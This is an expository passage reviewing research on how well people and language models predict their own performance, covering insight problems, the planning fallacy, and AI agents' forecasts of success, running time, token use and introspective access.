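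*Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016) describes a later experiment that did not find the same contrast. In it, 51 people watched 32 short videos of a magician and tried to work out how the tricks were done.

People also said whether each solution had come to them by insight. Their ratings of how close they were to a solution did not differ between solutions with and without insight. Solutions by insight were more often right, and people were more confident in them, but confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better when the solution had come without insight. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* relied on people's reports of insight, whereas Metcalfe and Wiebe had sorted the problems in advance, so the two experiments may not have compared the same thing. Still, ratings of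 closeness that stay flat and then jump don't seem to be a general mark of insight.

A student halfway through some algebra can use the time she has already spent to revise her estimate. She often can't do this when she is stuck on a puzzle, so if she has a deadline, she would do better to set a time limit before starting the puzzle and move on when it runs out.

### When will I finish?

The "planning fallacy", named by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is people's confidence that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured it in students.

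They first asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The students also gave a date on the assumption that everything went as well as it possibly could, and another on the assumption that everything went as badly as it possibly could. The averages cover the 33 who had finished when the records ended:

| | Best guess | If all goes well | If all goes badly |
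|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 33.9 | 27.4 | 48.6 |
| Actual days | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Finished by the predicted date | 30% | 11% | 49% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual days | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Fewer than half of the students finished by even their worst-case date. Yet the correlations are high, because students who predicted a later date generally did finish later. Correlation measures discrimination for times, as gamma does for solving problems, so these students discriminated well but were badly calibrated. Asking them to imagine the worst moved the average prediction closer to the truth, but the typical error stayed at about 23 days because some predictions were now much too late.

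A second study covered ordinary tasks that students meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. For academic tasks, they predicted 5.8 days on average and took 10.7. They were 74% certain of finishing by the date they named, but only 37% did. Students who were more certain were somewhat more likely to finish on time (a correlation of 0.29). In a third study, students were 84% certain and 44% finished on time, but their certainty was not reliably related to whether they did. Telling students that the researchers would check their predictions made no difference. *Backward planning*, a later paper, notes that researchers have since found this bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

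These results are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem. A student can estimate correctly that an essay needs ten hours of work and still finish it a week late, because she started late or other things came up. Deadlines had a large influence on when students finished. In the second study, students whose academic work had a deadline predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days, but they took 11.0 of the 12.9 days available. So the planning fallacy may be more a mistake about when one will do the work than about how fast one can think. K^n α concerns only how fast one can think.

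### What makes the estimates better

Records of how long past tasks took help people make predictions if they use them. In their third study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71% of the students' thoughts concerned plans for the task, and only 7% concerned past experiences. In the fourth study, they told some students to connect relevant past experiences with their prediction, and those students no longer showed the optimistic bias.

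Knowing one's record helps little if one doesn't apply it to the task at hand. Students in a classroom survey said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected, but they tended to blame each delay on an outside cause that was unlikely to recur. A student who blames a cold for last month's late essay may see no reason to expect this month's to be late.

Feedback can fail for similar reasons. Buehler and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people planning errands in an imaginary town overestimated how much they could fit in, even after being shown repeatedly that they were wrong. In Paynter and colleagues' arithmetic task, people learned after every problem whether their answer was right and fast enough. Their attempts at recall succeeded more often on problems they had seen more often, because practice had taught them the answers. But when Paynter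 and colleagues divided the session into quarters, the success rates were 27%, 20%, 36% and 45%, and the differences were not statistically reliable. It is therefore uncertain whether an hour's practice at judging helped, and 19 people are too few to settle it.

People can also use a record to correct a prediction arithmetically. The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted, so a student in the next year's class who predicts 20 days might plan for 33. This correction improves calibration but not discrimination, because multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change their order. That is fine for theses, where the order was already good, but it would do little for someone choosing among insight puzzles, because her own ranking of them is almost useless. She would do better to ask how many other people solved each one.

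Predictions about other people have their own bias, though. In the fifth study, observers who predicted when someone else would finish a task made more use of that person's past than the person did, but they overestimated how long the task would take.

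## How well do language models predict what they can solve?

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text one short piece (a *token*) at a time. Researchers call it an agent when it can also run commands, edit files and read the results. Language models are convenient for studying self-knowledge because a researcher can ask a model in one session to predict whether it can solve a problem, and give it the problem in a separate session, where the prediction can't influence the attempt.

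Researchers have asked models to predict whether they know a fact, whether they will solve a problem, and how much time or text the work will take. They have also studied how models revise these forecasts after partial work or failure. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

### Does it know the answer?

Early research mostly tested models on factual questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, and found that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin et al., 2023) tested 20 models and found that they had some ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, though people were considerably better at it.

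*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) judged newer models by their choices instead of their statements. In one game, a model could answer a question or pass. Most of the recent models had some success, but the part that seemed to come from introspection was small and varied between sets of questions. The models often relied on how hard a question looked.

A model's predictions of its own success can be highly accurate without showing that it can tell which questions it will get right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. But Llama3-70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so it would have done as well by predicting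 success every time.

### Will it solve the problem?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks in a single attempt. The models made their attempts separately from these estimates. Some of the models can reason at length before they reply, and the researchers turned this off so that a model couldn't solve the task first and then report the result as a forecast.

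Every model tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most were still better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve.

Studies of language models usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

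*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks, in which an agent has to change an existing program, typically across several files. Before the agent started work, a copy of the model forecast its chance of success. The copy could read the program but not run or change it. Over 100 tasks, the AUROC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With so few tasks, even the best score is not clearly above chance. Gemini forecast a 99% chance of success on average but solved 22% of the tasks.

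Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two models small enough to run on a personal device. The tasks required an agent to use a computer's command line, for example to repair software or process data. The table gives their results on the easier of two task sets. The average forecast is calculated from the success rate and the reported overconfidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

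| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Average forecast | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Brier score from always forecasting the model's own success rate | At most 0.20 | At most 0.25 | At most 0.24 |

The models' success rates differ by 31 percentage points, but their average forecasts differ by only nine. Each model would have scored better by forecasting its overall success rate for every task, although it would have needed a record of past attempts to know that rate. GLM-5.2 scored close to this baseline, and the small models scored much worse.

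A small model's forecast sometimes reflects its own limits. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded in 29. But on another task, both models forecast 88%, and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts while Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

### How long will it take?

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models to estimate how many seconds they would take on each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too long. Their estimates still rose with the actual times, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35, but two smaller models' estimates had no reliable relation to the actual times.

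Garikaparthi also assembled 11 pairs of tasks in which the task labelled harder took less time. GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two pairs, as we would expect if it judged duration by apparent difficulty. GPT-4o picked correctly in six, but 11 pairs are too few to conclude much from the difference.

More recent agents were somewhat better on longer work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, had three agents forecast their running times on 222 tasks, including exam questions, programming and automated research:

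| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median running time | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average overestimate | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 3 times |
| Typical error in either direction | 2.6 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |

These errors are about as large as those of the random forests that predicted a solver's running time on SAT competition problems. Forecasts also rose roughly in proportion to running times, so the agents were not just giving the same forecast every time. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would remove most of its bias, but a fixed correction would do little for Fable, whose errors are large in both directions.

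Unlike the students with their theses, the agents usually overestimated how long they would take, but they underestimated how much text they would process. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use to fix each of 500 reported faults in real software. All eight underestimated, especially the tokens they would have to read. An agent rereads its whole history at every round, so the amount it reads grows much faster than the amount it writes, and a forecast can easily leave out this rereading.

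The correlation between predicted and actual token use was never above 0.39. Part of the error may be unavoidable, because an agent's most expensive run on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest. The agents could inspect the software before predicting, and two of the older Claude models spent more than twice as much on predicting a task's cost as on doing the task. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on predicting it.

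### Revising the forecast

An agent halfway through a task has seen the code and tried some ideas, so its forecasts ought to improve. Kaddour and colleagues showed a copy of the model the work so far at several stages and asked for the chance of success. Each entry gives the average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets:

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
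|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter done | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Half done | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters done | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |

The models' forecasts of success fell as they worked, which brought GPT's and Gemini's closer to the truth but eventually made Claude's too low. The forecasts fell about as much on tasks the models solved as on tasks they failed, and only Gemini got better at telling the two apart. When the models saw the finished change to the program, their forecasts rose sharply.

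Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern on 499 software tasks, where the agent doing the work gave a new forecast of its success after every command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went. Only four of the ten models tested, all four from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after their first step. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks forecast a 77% chance of success on average, but 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, the average forecast had dropped to 65%.

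Even an improvement in AUROC is hard to interpret when researchers pool forecasts from many tasks and stages. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that the pooled score reflects differences in task difficulty and in how far the agent has got, as well as foresight. An agent that gives itself a 90% chance of success on tasks that look easy and 30% on tasks that look hard may score well without learning anything from its own progress.

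Failures on earlier tasks are also evidence of what a model can solve. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The models could decline contracts, and they were able to solve half of the tasks. The instructions told them to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

After eight contracts, every model still forecast success on more than half of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless became more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices and earned almost nothing. Most models became only slightly better at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't, so those that earned more did so mainly by taking fewer risks. The models' choices were roughly rational given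 the probabilities they stated, which suggests that their poor decisions came from their forecasts.

### Are newer models better?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models predict their own performance better. In the experiment with short Python tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. More capable models tended to learn more from the contracts, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Models that reason at length were no better than others at forecasting success on the longer software tasks. Bai and colleagues found that each newer Claude Sonnet model predicted its token use better than the last.

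Models can also become better calibrated without knowing themselves any better. If a model forecasts an 85% chance of success on every task, and its successor makes the same forecasts but solves 75% of the tasks instead of 40%, overconfidence falls from 45 points to 10. This partly explains GLM-5.2's advantage over the small models. Testing whether self-knowledge has improved also requires measuring discrimination, preferably on tasks that are equally hard for both models. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have successors, so their poor results may not describe current models.

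### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model that accurately predicts which problems it can solve may be using information about its own state, or only signs of difficulty that any informed observer could use. Philosophers use *privileged access* to mean a way of knowing one's own mind that others don't have.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained two models on a record of the first model's behaviour, then had both predict what the first would do in new cases. If the first model does better, it may be using information that isn't in the record. It might also be the more capable model, so they repeated the test with the roles reversed. Every model predicted itself better than the other models predicted it.

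*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports this with a different method. Other models predicted a model's behaviour better when given that model's explanations of its own answers than when given an outside model's explanations, even when the outside model was stronger.

Several other tests found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, but neither was better at predicting itself than the other model was at predicting it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no clear evidence of introspection when models judged whether sentences were grammatical.

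A model's apparent success at knowing itself can also disappear when researchers compare it with an outside observer. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its writing is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the actual setting, and that a different model can infer the temperature just as accurately from the text.

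These tests concern behaviour in general. Xiao and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting whether their own answers would be correct. After the same training, Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.2% and Llama3-70B scored 77.6%, and the two were about equally good at predicting either model's success. Data from other models helped more. A small model predicted Gemma3-27B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.87 when trained on the answers of eight models, and 0.81 when trained on Gemma's alone. In this comparison, the small model could see the answer as well as the question. Similarly, other students' results were a better guide than a student's own ranking to which puzzles she would solve.

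In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can hide privileged access. Two models are both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a signal in one model's internal state that predicts whether it will answer correctly will usually predict the other's success too. They therefore looked at questions that only one of the two models got right.

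One study recorded each model's internal state after it had read a question and before it answered. Instead of asking the models for forecasts, it trained a simple classifier to predict from this state whether a particular model would be right. On factual questions where the models differed, a classifier that used the model's own state beat one that used another model's state, with a gain in AUROC of 0.015 to 0.034 on two sets of trivia questions. On mathematics problems where the models differed, the model's own state gave no advantage.

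This shows that the models contain a little private information about facts, but not that they use it when asked for a forecast. They may leave a lot of information unused. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), an agent's internal states predicted its success on command-line tasks with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.63 for its token probabilities. But a high AUROC from internal states is evidence of privileged access only if another model's states predict the agent's success less well.

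### Do the results fit the theory?

The contrast between facts and mathematics is the closest match to Duc's distinction. Models differ in which facts they store, and a model's internal state partly reflects whether it has stored a given fact. Whether it can solve a mathematical problem seems to depend on features of the problem that other models can also detect, so it has to estimate its chances from those features, as a reasoner does when it recognises which class a problem belongs to.

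But success on mathematics wasn't always harder to forecast. The figures that Ashuach and colleagues report for the best layer of each of their three main models imply an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.81 for facts, 0.76 to 0.86 for one set of mathematics problems, and 0.70 to 0.73 for another. A forecaster can do well on a set that mixes easy and hard problems just by recognising which are which, so accurate forecasting doesn't require private access to one's own state.

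Models can be overconfident about work they have finished. GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished changes a 73% chance of being correct when 35% were, and on the task that Qwen3.5-9B solved once in 32 attempts, it judged 31 of the attempts successful. Under Duc's axiom, an ability is easy to notice once the derivation is complete, but the axiom applies only to a reasoner that can *reliably* derive the answer. These agents had produced answers without a reliable way to check them, and a change to a program can look right and still fail its tests.

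The models' forecasts became somewhat better calibrated when Kaddour and colleagues told them to look for bugs before judging a finished change. Average calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT lowered its forecasts equally for good and bad changes, so it got no better at telling them apart. A statistical correction based on past results reduced GPT's error to 0.01, but didn't help it tell good changes from bad ones either.

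Even after finishing a task, a language model needs the right record to know how long the task took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long 23 completed tasks had taken. With the full record, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically wrong by 7%. When they removed timestamps and other clues to the time, along with the model's hidden reasoning, its typical error grew to a factor of more than five. Most of that error came from short exam questions, and without those the factor was 1.7. Unlike Duc's reasoner, which counts units of time as they pass, a language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from its record.
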